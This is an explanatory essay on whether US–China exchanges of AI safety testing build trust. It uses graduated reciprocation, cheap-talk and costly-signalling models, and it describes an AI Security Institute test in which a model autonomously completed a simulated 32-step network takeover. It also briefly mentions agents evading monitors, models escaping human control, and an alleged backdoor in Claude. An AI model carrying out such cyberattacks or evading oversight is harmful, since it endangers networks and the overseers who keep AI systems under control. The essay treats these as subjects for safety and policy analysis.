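# Shared AI safety testing between rival powers: does it build trust or only signal it?

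## What shared safety testing is and what it would mean for it to build trust

Shared safety testing means that rival powers exchange methods for testing AI models for danger, the results of those tests, or access to the models. The rivals that matter most are the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The two governments are competing for the lead in AI, but The Straits Times (2026) reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* that a new dialogue between them is to include sharing testing methods.

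Supporters hope that such exchanges will build trust, and that trust may later let both sides slow down together. Sceptics reply that a government intent on racing could hand over a testing manual just as readily. The disagreement is partly about what a safety test reveals and partly about what "trust" means.

### What a safety test does

Safety testing a frontier model means trying to find out whether it can do something dangerous, or will do it when it shouldn't. Nobody can tell this from the model's design. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers often discover what a model can do only by probing it after training.

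*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how, in April 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested whether a model from the American company Anthropic could carry out a cyberattack on its own. The institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and counted the steps it completed. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

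The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. The score also depends on how much effort the testers put in. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. A test result therefore describes how a model performs in a particular environment with a particular budget, and a government that receives only the score from a rival learns rather little.

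China has its own safety tests that it could share in an exchange. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. Shanghai AI Lab has also developed tests for extreme risks.

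### What rivals can exchange

*Methods* are the instructions for running tests. For "The Last Ones", they would include the layout of the network, the list of steps, the scoring rules and the techniques for getting the best performance from the model. Sharing a method reveals what a state worries about and how well it can test for it, but nothing about any particular model.

That makes methods the easiest thing to share, but sharing them still carries risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve the model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their systems. A precise measure of a dangerous ability could also guide someone trying to build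 a model that has it. Some tests, such as those of whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons, involve information that governments keep secret for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Results* show what a particular model did under particular conditions, provided the state sharing them reports them truthfully. Companies already publish results in system cards, documents that set out a model's uses, limits and test findings. Outsiders can read a system card without having access to the model, so the developer's secrets are protected, but outsiders can't check much. Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have several reasons to overstate or understate what their models can do.

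*Access* to a model, or a joint exercise in which both sides test it, lets a partner observe the model's behaviour directly, including behaviour that its developer did not know about or did not report. The safety institutes of the United States and Britain, which are allies, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues note that a joint exercise may give the partner privileged access to the testing systems as well as the models, and a hostile partner could tamper with either. Such access or joint testing is very unlikely between Washington and Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend keeping access to American models off the agenda, and report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

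One exception, which favors Western testers, is that many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and test them. The British institute tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way, without needing an agreement with Beijing. On 70 cyber tasks, the two models matched closed frontier models from four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Chinese testers could not do the same with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic kept it from public release.

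Most proposals for a US–China exchange focus on testing methods. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to compare testing protocols and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke a model into harmful behaviour) for three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also singles out ways of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens.

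### Small steps, cheap words and costly acts

Diplomats and political scientists already have names for the ways in which rivals try to reassure each other.

A *confidence-building measure* is a step, short of arms limits, that rivals take to make their conduct more predictable and less threatening to each other. Cold War governments set up crisis hotlines and invited observers to military exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for war. Shoker and colleagues list sharing AI tests and joint red teaming among such measures for AI. A measure can be in place and still fail when it is needed. During the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary.

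*Graduated reciprocation* is a strategy devised by the American psychologist Charles Osgood. One side announces a small conciliatory step, takes it, and invites the other to match it. If the other side does, the next step is larger. Two feuding neighbours might reconcile this way. One trims the shared hedge and mentions that quieter evenings would be welcome. If the other turns the music down, the first offers to split the cost of a new fence.

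*Cheap talk* is a message that requires no sacrifice from its sender and commits the sender to nothing, so an insincere sender can send it too. Examples are a used-car seller who says the car has never given any trouble and a government that declares its support for responsible AI but changes nothing. Cheap talk can be true, but the listener can't tell from the words alone.

A *costly signal* is an act that a sincere sender is willing to take and an insincere one will usually avoid because it would hurt them more. A car seller sends one by adding a two-year warranty, which is a heavy expense only if the car is bad. Among states, Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the example of cutting military investment, which hurts a government that plans to expand more than one that doesn't. These acts are informative because of that difference. An exchange of tests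 might therefore take years and a great deal of money and still tell neither side much, if a government bent on racing would find it no more painful than any other government would.

### Three meanings of trust

The most familiar meaning of trust is *belief in a rival's intentions*. Yoder and Haynes, who follow a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, treat trust as one state's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. This trust can be low without being zero, and it can be mistaken.

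*Belief in a rival's competence* is confidence that its testers would catch a dangerous model in time. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found Shanghai AI Lab's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's. That is a reason to think better of Chinese testing, but hardly a reason to think that Beijing would ever slow down. Competence still matters a great deal, because even a well-meaning country with poor tests could fail to catch a model that escapes human control and threatens its rival as well as itself.

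*Reliance on checks* needs neither belief. The Open Skies Treaty lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, using certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A government could learn from those flights even if it thought the worst of the other state. The equivalents for AI would be ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used, or that a reported test result is accurate. Bucknall and colleagues say the methods for checking computing power are still at an early stage. They use "mutual trust" to mean trust in the checking tools, which both sides might accept more easily if they had developed them together.

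An exchange can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. American and Chinese laboratories might agree on exactly how to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks while each government remains certain that the other would cheat on any pause. Before one round of US–China talks, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wrote that the talks required mutual self-interest and not mutual trust. This reads most naturally as a claim about trust in the other side's intentions, but a state that wants to learn from its rival's tests still needs some confidence in their quality.

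### Why two powers might race when both would rather not

Each power may prefer that both hold back on the most dangerous AI development, yet still race because it doubts that the other would hold back. Better tests alone would not solve this problem, which is why trust in intentions gets most of the attention.

Whether this describes the real situation depends on what kind of power each one is. A *sincere power* is a state that would hold back on AI if it believed its rival would too. An *exploitative power* is a state that would keep racing even if its rival held back. Yoder and Haynes use the words "benign" and "hostile" for the same division, and give each type a set of payoffs, where a higher number means an outcome the state likes better:

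| Outcome | Value to a sincere power | Value to an exploitative power |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races while its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −1 | −1 |

An exploitative power does better by racing whatever its rival does, so no reassurance will stop it. A sincere power's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its rival holding back. On average, holding back is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and racing is worth *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. Two sincere powers that each put the chance at 40% will race each other, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right to worry.

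*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, as so dangerous that even the winner gains little. It values joint restraint at 10 for each side, racing while the other holds back at 2, racing together at 1, and being the only one to stop at 0. With those payoffs, a sincere power should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above one in nine. The numbers are illustrative, and how much trust restraint requires depends on how bad each side thinks a race would be and how much it fears being the only one to stop.

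Some analysts doubt that there are any sincere powers to reassure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In that model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with a weight for how intense the rivalry is, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. If both governments measure security this way, both are exploitative in the sense used here, and there is no basis for trust.

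*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the role of trust depends on how much each state fears losing control of superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider that catastrophe terrible enough, each will pause whatever the other does. If both consider it less serious than losing the race, racing is the only stable outcome, which is most likely when the two are closely matched. Trust decides the outcome between these extremes, where both prefer a joint pause to a joint race but each fears being the only one to stop. (If their fears differ, a cautious leader may pause while the state behind it races to catch up.) This implies that test results could change a government's behaviour without changing its opinion of the rival. A government that watched its own models slip out of control in tests might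 come to fear the race itself enough for trust to begin to matter.

The two types are a simplification. A government contains factions, companies do most of the building, and a state could be sincere about engineered pathogens but exploitative about military advantage. One side may also have misread the contest from the start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that, so far, only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. But the simplification clarifies what "building trust" would have to mean if it is to lead to restraint. The exchange would have to make a sincere power think its rival is more likely to be sincere too. That change would be justified only if a sincere rival is more likely than an exploitative one to take part, or to behave in some visibly different way afterwards.

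There are four main views of shared safety testing. Optimists think exchanging tests builds trust, because each small step that a rival matches gives a sincere power more reason to risk a larger one. Skeptics answer that an exploitative power gives up almost nothing by taking part, so taking part is no evidence of sincerity. Others make the more modest claim that the exchange is useful even without trust, because each side benefits from getting better at catching dangerous models. The harshest critics think it legitimizes the AI race by making continued racing look responsible, which weakens the pressure to slow down.

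## The case that shared testing builds trust

The idea that small matched steps can lead rivals to larger ones comes from Osgood's *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He began with the arms race, in which one side takes a step it considers defensive, the other sees a threat and answers with a bigger step, and both end up in more danger. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) blamed much of this on people who are so sure their own side is good that they excuse an act when "we" do it and condemn the same act when "they" do. His example was sending troops to a friendly country on an enemy's border.

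This kind of escalation can happen without any agreement. One side acts alone, the other responds, and the steps grow. Osgood thought a government could run the process in the other direction by replacing threats with conciliatory acts. He called this an arms race in reverse, according to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine that quotes his original rules.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a similar spiral in AI. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. She also cites a Chinese government database's report of an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. She fears that such moves could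 undermine the new dialogue between the two governments. Optimists hope that exchanging tests could start to reverse the spiral.

### Osgood's rules applied to testing

Osgood's rules are meant to help a government make friendly gestures that a suspicious rival can believe, without weakening itself in the meantime.

A government should announce each step publicly before taking it, and say that the step is part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension. A rival that has heard the reason in advance is less likely to be alarmed or to suspect a worse one. Tests are easy to announce. For example, Washington could say in March that in June it will give Beijing its procedure for checking whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop. Neither side has regularly been this open, and Xiao notes that Beijing has not yet set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue.

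The government must then do what it announced, on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return. Osgood wanted each step to be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible. Sharing a test manual is harder to verify than older gestures such as pulling a division back from a border, which the other side can watch. The recipient can check whether the test works by trying it on a model whose weights anyone can download, but it can't tell whether the donor left something out of the manual or kept a better version.

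Osgood wanted the announcement to invite a response without demanding a particular one. If a government specifies what it wants back, the invitation starts to sound like a threat. He also believed that opponents soften most when they choose to make a conciliatory move themselves. Testing suits this rule because each country has something the other lacks. China could answer an American test of cyber skills with tests in Chinese, for instance, which need a knowledge of the language and culture that American testers may not have. The freedom to choose also matters politically. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), favours a mutual exchange of evaluation methods and red teaming. But she says that China would not accept a passive place in a system of risk assessment that the United States defined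 alone.

Throughout, a government should *keep its capacity to retaliate*. Osgood would have kept enough nuclear weapons to answer a nuclear attack and enough conventional forces to answer a conventional one. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Osgood's 1980 version of the rules put much more weight on protection against a rival that defects. Shared testing fits this rule well, because a country that shares a test gives up no chips, models or researchers. It can also stop sharing as soon as the rival misbehaves, though it can't take back what it has already taught.

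If the rival does not respond, the government should persist for a considerable time. Osgood compared this to the steady pounding of a nail, and his 1962 rules told governments to continue even when tension was rising elsewhere. He admitted that the advice annoyed most military men. Tests are cheap enough for a government to keep offering them, though an American president who kept sending tests to Beijing and got nothing back would probably have trouble explaining it to Congress.

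Finally, the steps should grow only as the rival matches them. A comparable response justifies a somewhat larger risk next time. Without one, the steps continue at about the same size. Shared testing suits this approach because rivals can start by sharing a list of topics, then share a method, and then hold a joint exercise, with each step exposing more than the last.

### Four steps, from a list to a joint test

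The two governments could begin by publishing a shared list of test topics under both their names. They should be able to agree on one. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. The comparison left out international declarations, so it reflects what each country was telling its own public. But it relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. Each side would learn from a new list whether the other's current leaders still have these worries, and which topics they refuse to include.

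Next, each side shares its written test method for one topic, such as whether an AI agent stops when told to. The testers can then see how their counterparts set up the situation, what they count as a failure, and how hard they push the model. An American tester might find that the Chinese method tests for a failure she had never thought to try. She would then have a better test and a higher opinion of her Chinese counterparts.

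Then both sides run both tests on the same open-weight model and swap scores. Each can repeat the other's work, so a false report would be fairly easy to catch. Each side would learn whether the other's testers are accurate when someone can check their work. It is harder to know how those testers would report on a secret model of their own.

The last step is a *jointly run test* of that same public model. The teams could meet in a third country, which Xiao recommends as a safe place for technical exchanges. Working side by side, each team would see which odd results the others investigate, which they dismiss, and how they react when a model behaves unexpectedly. The practical problems look manageable, at least among friendly countries. Bucknall and colleagues report that an international network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China, has already run a pilot testing exercise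 with software from Britain and Singapore.

By the end, each government would know a good deal about the other's competence and a little about its honesty, and neither would have had to slow down. Optimists hope that officials could then try a more demanding step. For example, one government might announce that it will hold back any model that fails the shared test, and invite the other to do the same.

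### What happened in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested Osgood's strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is always tempted to defect. Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University ran several of these experiments. His subjects typically played 30 rounds against an opponent whose strategy the researchers had fixed in advance.

In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play against an opponent using one of four strategies. In the first, based on Osgood, the opponent declared its general intentions, announced its specific choices and sometimes retaliated when the subject exploited it. The second was competitive and used announcements to deceive. The third was tit-for-tat, copying the subject's last move, without communication. The fourth cooperated half the time.

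Osgood's strategy brought more cooperation than any of the others, from both groups and individuals. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply it to governments, since earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. But the advantage disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, when all four opponents were cooperating every time without announcing it. In this experiment, Osgood's strategy seems mainly to have produced cooperation sooner.

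A government that makes the first conciliatory move also risks being taken advantage of. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested whether Osgood's strategy works despite that risk. The 96 subjects played 30 rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten and every time in the last ten. In the middle ten, the opponent either continued as before or switched to Osgood's strategy. Some subjects chose before the opponent, some at the same time, and some afterwards, when they could most easily take advantage of it. Osgood's strategy raised cooperation in all three cases, and the effect lasted through the final ten rounds, when the opponent no longer retaliated.

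*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) gives some reason to doubt that those subjects were only responding to a kinder opponent. The researchers sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors, and in the middle ten rounds compared Osgood's strategy with tit-for-tat and with unconditional cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to Osgood's strategy, so combining announcements with limited retaliation apparently achieved something that generosity alone did not. The competitors' response is especially relevant because they rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did, and many officials in Washington and Beijing probably see the other capital in much the same way.

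How much of this applies to states is uncertain. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between countries. In both the laboratory and international studies, reciprocity generally worked when one side combined it with unilateral gestures to break a deadlock. That agreement is the best reason to take the games seriously. But there is little international evidence on Osgood's full strategy, which he thought governments had really tried only once, during the thaw between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963.

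Conditions in the games were also more favorable to the strategy than they are likely to be in world politics. A government may wait months for a response and still not know whether its rival sent a serious test or a useless one. The subjects faced the same two choices in every round, whereas Osgood's plan depends on raising the stakes. In all three experiments, the opponent ended up cooperating every time. Lindskold and his colleagues showed that people respond well to a conciliatory partner, but they did not test whether people can recognize one who cooperates on small things while preparing to cheat on a large one. Some competitors may also have cooperated only to avoid retaliation, which requires no trust in anyone's intentions.

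### Who wants to start with testing

Present-day proposals resemble the early part of Osgood's sequence, but their authors promise less than he did.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose that technical experts from government agencies meet regularly to compare their methods. They reject bargaining, so neither side would make its own testing conditional on a concession from the other. They borrow this approach from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. The agenda might later include limits on releasing models, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. The proposal follows Osgood's order of events but drops his insistence that the size of each step depend on the other side's response to the previous one.

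One proposed model for cooperation on AI safety is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each leader already favoured this policy, so negotiators only had to settle the timing and context of the announcement. The statement shows that the two governments can reach an understanding without a treaty, though such an understanding may require little of either.

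Xiao goes further on testing and sees room for the two countries to move towards common evaluation methods and expectations about testing before release, with a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She also proposes that each government name emergency contacts for AI incidents, as an initial confidence-building measure that could grow into a fuller system for crises. She says the aims are to manage shared risks, reduce misunderstandings and build "technical confidence" while competition continues. These aims mostly concern trust in competence, and she does not predict that either side will hold back.

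The proposals differ on how much hostility between governments the exchange can survive. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls on AI chips out of the talks, and argue that even Americans who favour tighter controls can support the exchange. Xiao thinks progress depends on a minimum of mutual confidence, and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Osgood would have agreed with Xiao, since he held that threats and conciliation destroy each other's credibility when a government mixes them. If he was right, a well-designed exchange of tests could still fail to build trust because of what the two governments were doing elsewhere.

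Xiao's condition is also a problem for the optimists. If an exchange needs some confidence before it can start, it can hardly be the original source of that confidence. Osgood's solution was for one side to begin alone, with a step so safe that it requires no trust. Sharing a test method that a government would be content to make public might be such a step.

### Is the step too small to notice?

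However, a step that is safe to take may not convince a rival. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Osgood's steps had to be small and reversible enough to protect American security, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. Sharing a test method easily meets the first requirement but may well fail the second, because the generals and party leaders whose minds would have to change might never hear of it.

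The optimists can reply that small pieces of evidence add up. Suppose that Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that China is a sincere power. Suppose also that a sincere China would match a given step 90% of the time, and an exploitative China 60% of the time. If China does match it, the chance that it is sincere rises to

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

A second matched step raises it to 60%, and a third to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they show how three exchanges could matter together even though none would convince anyone alone.

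This calculation wrongly treats every response as new evidence. An exploitative power that has decided to pretend to cooperate will probably match all the easy steps, so the second and third responses add almost nothing to the first. Evidence keeps accumulating only if later steps are harder for an exploitative power to match. The optimists' case therefore depends on the exchange moving beyond a long series of equally easy technical meetings to more demanding steps.

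Cooperation also becomes riskier as it grows. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who objected that nothing in Osgood's strategy ensures that a rival who was trustworthy on small matters will remain so when it has more to gain by cheating. Osgood guarded against this by limiting the risk of each step, so that a betrayal would hurt the side that took it but not ruin it. That works for sharing test methods and probably for sharing test results. It is less reassuring for a halt to building the most powerful models, where a rival that secretly kept going might gain a lead the other could never close. The optimists' approach therefore eventually requires a step riskier than any before it.

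### Do the tests teach a rival how to build the danger?

Other critics think the exchange would give away too much, because good tests also help developers. Techniques that get a model through the British institute's simulated cyberattack could help a real attacker too, and a team trying to build a more dangerous model could use the scoring system to see whether each change worked.

A country that believes it is ahead has more reason to worry about this, because even equal help in both directions may narrow its lead. Sharing test questions can also make the results unreliable. Bucknall and colleagues note that overlap between a model's training data and the test questions inflates its scores. A developer that had the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, making its model look more capable or better behaved than it is.

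Sharing some parts of the testing process risks a more serious leak than sharing others. Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical safety work for four kinds of risk: advancing AI capabilities in general, helping the rival in particular, exposing other secrets, and giving a hostile partner a chance to commit sabotage. They judged verification methods and written protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but they did not advise rivals to avoid the harder areas.

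Protocols are easier to cooperate on because they mostly record what both sides already know. An agreement on what level of risk is unacceptable, or on what developers should do when a model reaches it, doesn't have to reveal how anyone's models work. Sharing general software for running tests, such as the British institute's Inspect, probably carries little risk of exposing national secrets. The techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are far more sensitive. Early prototypes suggest that testers can run an evaluation without disclosing the test data, so two rivals might eventually be able to test each other's models while keeping their questions private.

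The leakage objection is strong against handing over a complete test of cyber or biological skills, but weak against most of what a first exchange would contain. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals can avoid the problem by working on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. That is safe, but it strengthens the other objection. Neither government would learn much about how the other handles a model that can break into a power grid, even after years of successful cooperation on biased answers.

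The systems that monitor and control AI models may be a better subject for shared testing. According to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluating these systems does not seem to carry the same risks as evaluating the models directly. The two countries could compare ways of checking whether a monitoring system notices an AI agent trying to evade it. Such a test addresses a danger to both countries and would be of limited use to someone trying to build a more powerful model. If developers did compete for higher scores on it, monitoring would probably improve.

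## The case that it is cheap talk

The sceptics' main objection is that if a test is safe for a sincere government to share, it is just as safe for an exploitative one. They therefore see no new reason for either side to trust the other, even if the tests are good, both sides hand them over honestly and the meetings go well.

The objection draws on the economics of cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) survey in *Cheap Talk*. Shared testing takes resources and the recipient can check part of it, so it is not pure cheap talk, but the theory helps to show how much a rival could learn from it.

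### When a listener can believe words

Farrell and Rabin think that talk is sometimes useful. They imagine a company deciding whether to give an employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would find the easy job boring when she is able and the demanding job stressful when she is less able, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the company can believe what she says.

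If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company will learn nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Sally's claim is self-signaling when she prefers the job that suits her ability, but not when she wants the better-paid job regardless.

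"We would hold back on AI if you did" is not self-signaling, because a power would want its rival to believe it whether or not it was true. A sincere power wants to be believed because it likes mutual restraint best, while an exploitative power wants its rival to stop while it carries on. A government that hears the message should therefore be as suspicious as it was before. The same is true of exchanging test methods if both kinds of power are equally willing to take part.

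Sharing a safety test honestly does not show that a power can be trusted. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but can't lie, as the other. A test method is fairly close to the verifiable end, since the recipient can try it out. But trying it out shows only whether the test works, and an exploitative power can have good tests too.

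Results on a private model are harder to verify, and governments have reasons to distort them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when two sides' interests partly conflict, the sender can credibly reveal which of several broad ranges the truth falls in, but nothing more exact.

Suppose that China rates the danger of its strongest model from 0 to 100, and that Washington initially thinks every rating is equally likely. China would like Washington to believe that the danger is 10 points lower than it is. If Washington took exact ratings at face value, China would subtract 10. Once Washington learned to add the 10 back, China would subtract 20, and Washington would soon be unable to learn anything from the ratings.

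China could still credibly say whether the rating was above or below 70. Washington's best guess would be 85 if it heard "above" and 35 if it heard "below". If the true rating were 80, China would like Washington to believe 70. It would do better to say "above", truthfully, because 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is. But if China wanted to understate the danger by 25 points or more, even this crude report would no longer be credible.

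MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that when two sides' interests are completely opposed, talk leaves them no better off than meaningless noise would. How much Washington and Beijing can learn from each other's words therefore depends on how far they want to avoid the same outcomes. They may have enough in common to be honest about a model that has escaped human control, but not about which of them is ahead.

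### What a believable step has to cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can try to make a rival believe them. They can *sink costs* by paying up front, as a government does when it mobilizes troops, or *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for abandoning. Sharing test methods does little of either, because most of the documents already exist and few voters would notice if the exchange stopped.

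Expense alone does not make joint testing a credible signal, however, because the expense has to deter an exploitative power but not a sincere one. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

Kydd's model has two rounds. In each, both states decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Between the rounds, each state sees what the other did and revises its opinion of the other. For AI, the second round could be a pause in building the most dangerous models, and the first could be an earlier step that is either more or less important than the pause.

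Adding one point to each of the payoffs tabulated earlier changes nobody's choices. A sincere power then values mutual restraint at 3, racing while its rival holds back at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. An exploitative power values mutual restraint at 2 and racing while its rival holds back at 3, and its other two values are the same. Each side thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is sincere.

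An exploitative power could fake cooperation in the first round to fool a sincere rival in the second. Whatever its rival did, it would lose one point in the first round, multiplied by that round's importance relative to the second. It has a 30% chance of facing a sincere rival, and fooling one would give it 3 points in the second round instead of 1, so its expected gain in that round is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. It will therefore fake cooperation unless the first round is at least 60% as important as the second, which is the pause itself.

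A sincere power also takes a risk by cooperating first. It gains one point if its rival is sincere and loses one if not, so on average it loses 0.4 times the importance of the first step. But it also has a 30% chance of reaching mutual restraint, which is worth 3 instead of 1, so it too expects to gain 0.6. It will therefore accept a first step up to 1.5 times as important as the pause. If the first step is between 0.6 and 1.5 times as important as the pause, only sincere powers cooperate, so the first round shows which powers are sincere.

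Sharing a test manual is nowhere near 60% as important as pausing the most advanced AI development. Kydd answers that a suitable first step always exists, because states that trust each other less can start with less. With trust at 10%, the first step would need to be only 20% to 25% as important as the pause. But that range is narrow, and diplomats have no way to measure how important a step is to a rival. They could easily choose one too minor to prove anything or too risky for anyone to take.

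Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for money. The computer assigned each player the preferences of a sincere or an exploitative power, and players knew the chance that their partner was sincere (one third, one half or two thirds). When the first round was only a fifth as important as the second, sincere players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. When it was twice as important, they made nearly 85%. Players also became more trusting after a partner took a bigger risk, so Kydd's mechanism seems to be real.

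But it worked much less well than the theory predicts. When the chance of a sincere partner was one third, pairs of sincere players failed to cooperate in the final round 60–80% of the time, even when the first steps were roughly the right size. Some players were so pessimistic that they lost money. In one version with high trust, cooperating first earned an average of 91 cents and refusing earned 65, yet many sincere players still refused. Experienced officials may reason better than students, but they also have more to lose, and their colleagues would blame them for trusting the wrong country.

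### What three different steps would prove

The invented numbers below illustrate the difference between cheap and costly steps. Washington starts with a 0.3 probability that China is sincere, then sees whether China takes a particular step.

| Step | Sincere powers that would take it | Exploitative powers that would take it | Probability of sincerity if China takes it | Probability if China does not |
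|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | 95% | 85% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Sharing damaging results on its strongest model | 60% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Delaying a release | 40% | 2% | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The calculation for damaging results is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

The effect on American policy depends on how much trust restraint requires. With the payoffs above, a sincere United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. If a sincere China would hold back and an exploitative China would always race, the United States must therefore think China is more than 50% likely to be sincere. An exchange of methods does not raise the probability that far, so Washington should still race after one, but it should hold back after China shares damaging results or delays a release.

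A step toward shared testing is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere power is more likely to take it than an insincere one. To raise the probability that a power is sincere from 0.3 to 0.5, the step must be about 2.3 times as likely to come from a sincere power as from an insincere one. For sharing testing methods, that ratio is only 1.1.

By these numbers, China's refusal to share methods would lower Washington's estimate to 0.13, a much bigger change than its agreement would cause. An easy exchange may therefore be better at exposing a power that won't make even a small effort than at identifying a sincere one. But most sincere powers in the example would not delay a release, so Washington would often be wrong to treat the lack of a delay as proof of bad faith.

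The example may even overstate how strongly sharing methods indicates sincerity. An exploitative power might be especially keen to join if it expected to learn its rival's best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. If 95% of exploitative powers took part and only 85% of sincere ones did, China's participation would slightly *lower* the probability that it is sincere, to 0.28.

### Four ways to pay

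In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek added two kinds of cost to Fearon's two. He sorted costs by whether the sender pays now or later, and by whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI. The last column of the table extends them to an exchange of tests.

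| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example for AI from CSET | A version for shared testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test models | A president promises to block any model that fails the shared test |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building test facilities | Each government builds a laboratory for joint tests |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Keeping account of AI chips in data centres | Each government funds a permanent joint testing staff |
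| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily | Each government puts down a deposit and gets it back if it keeps to the agreement |

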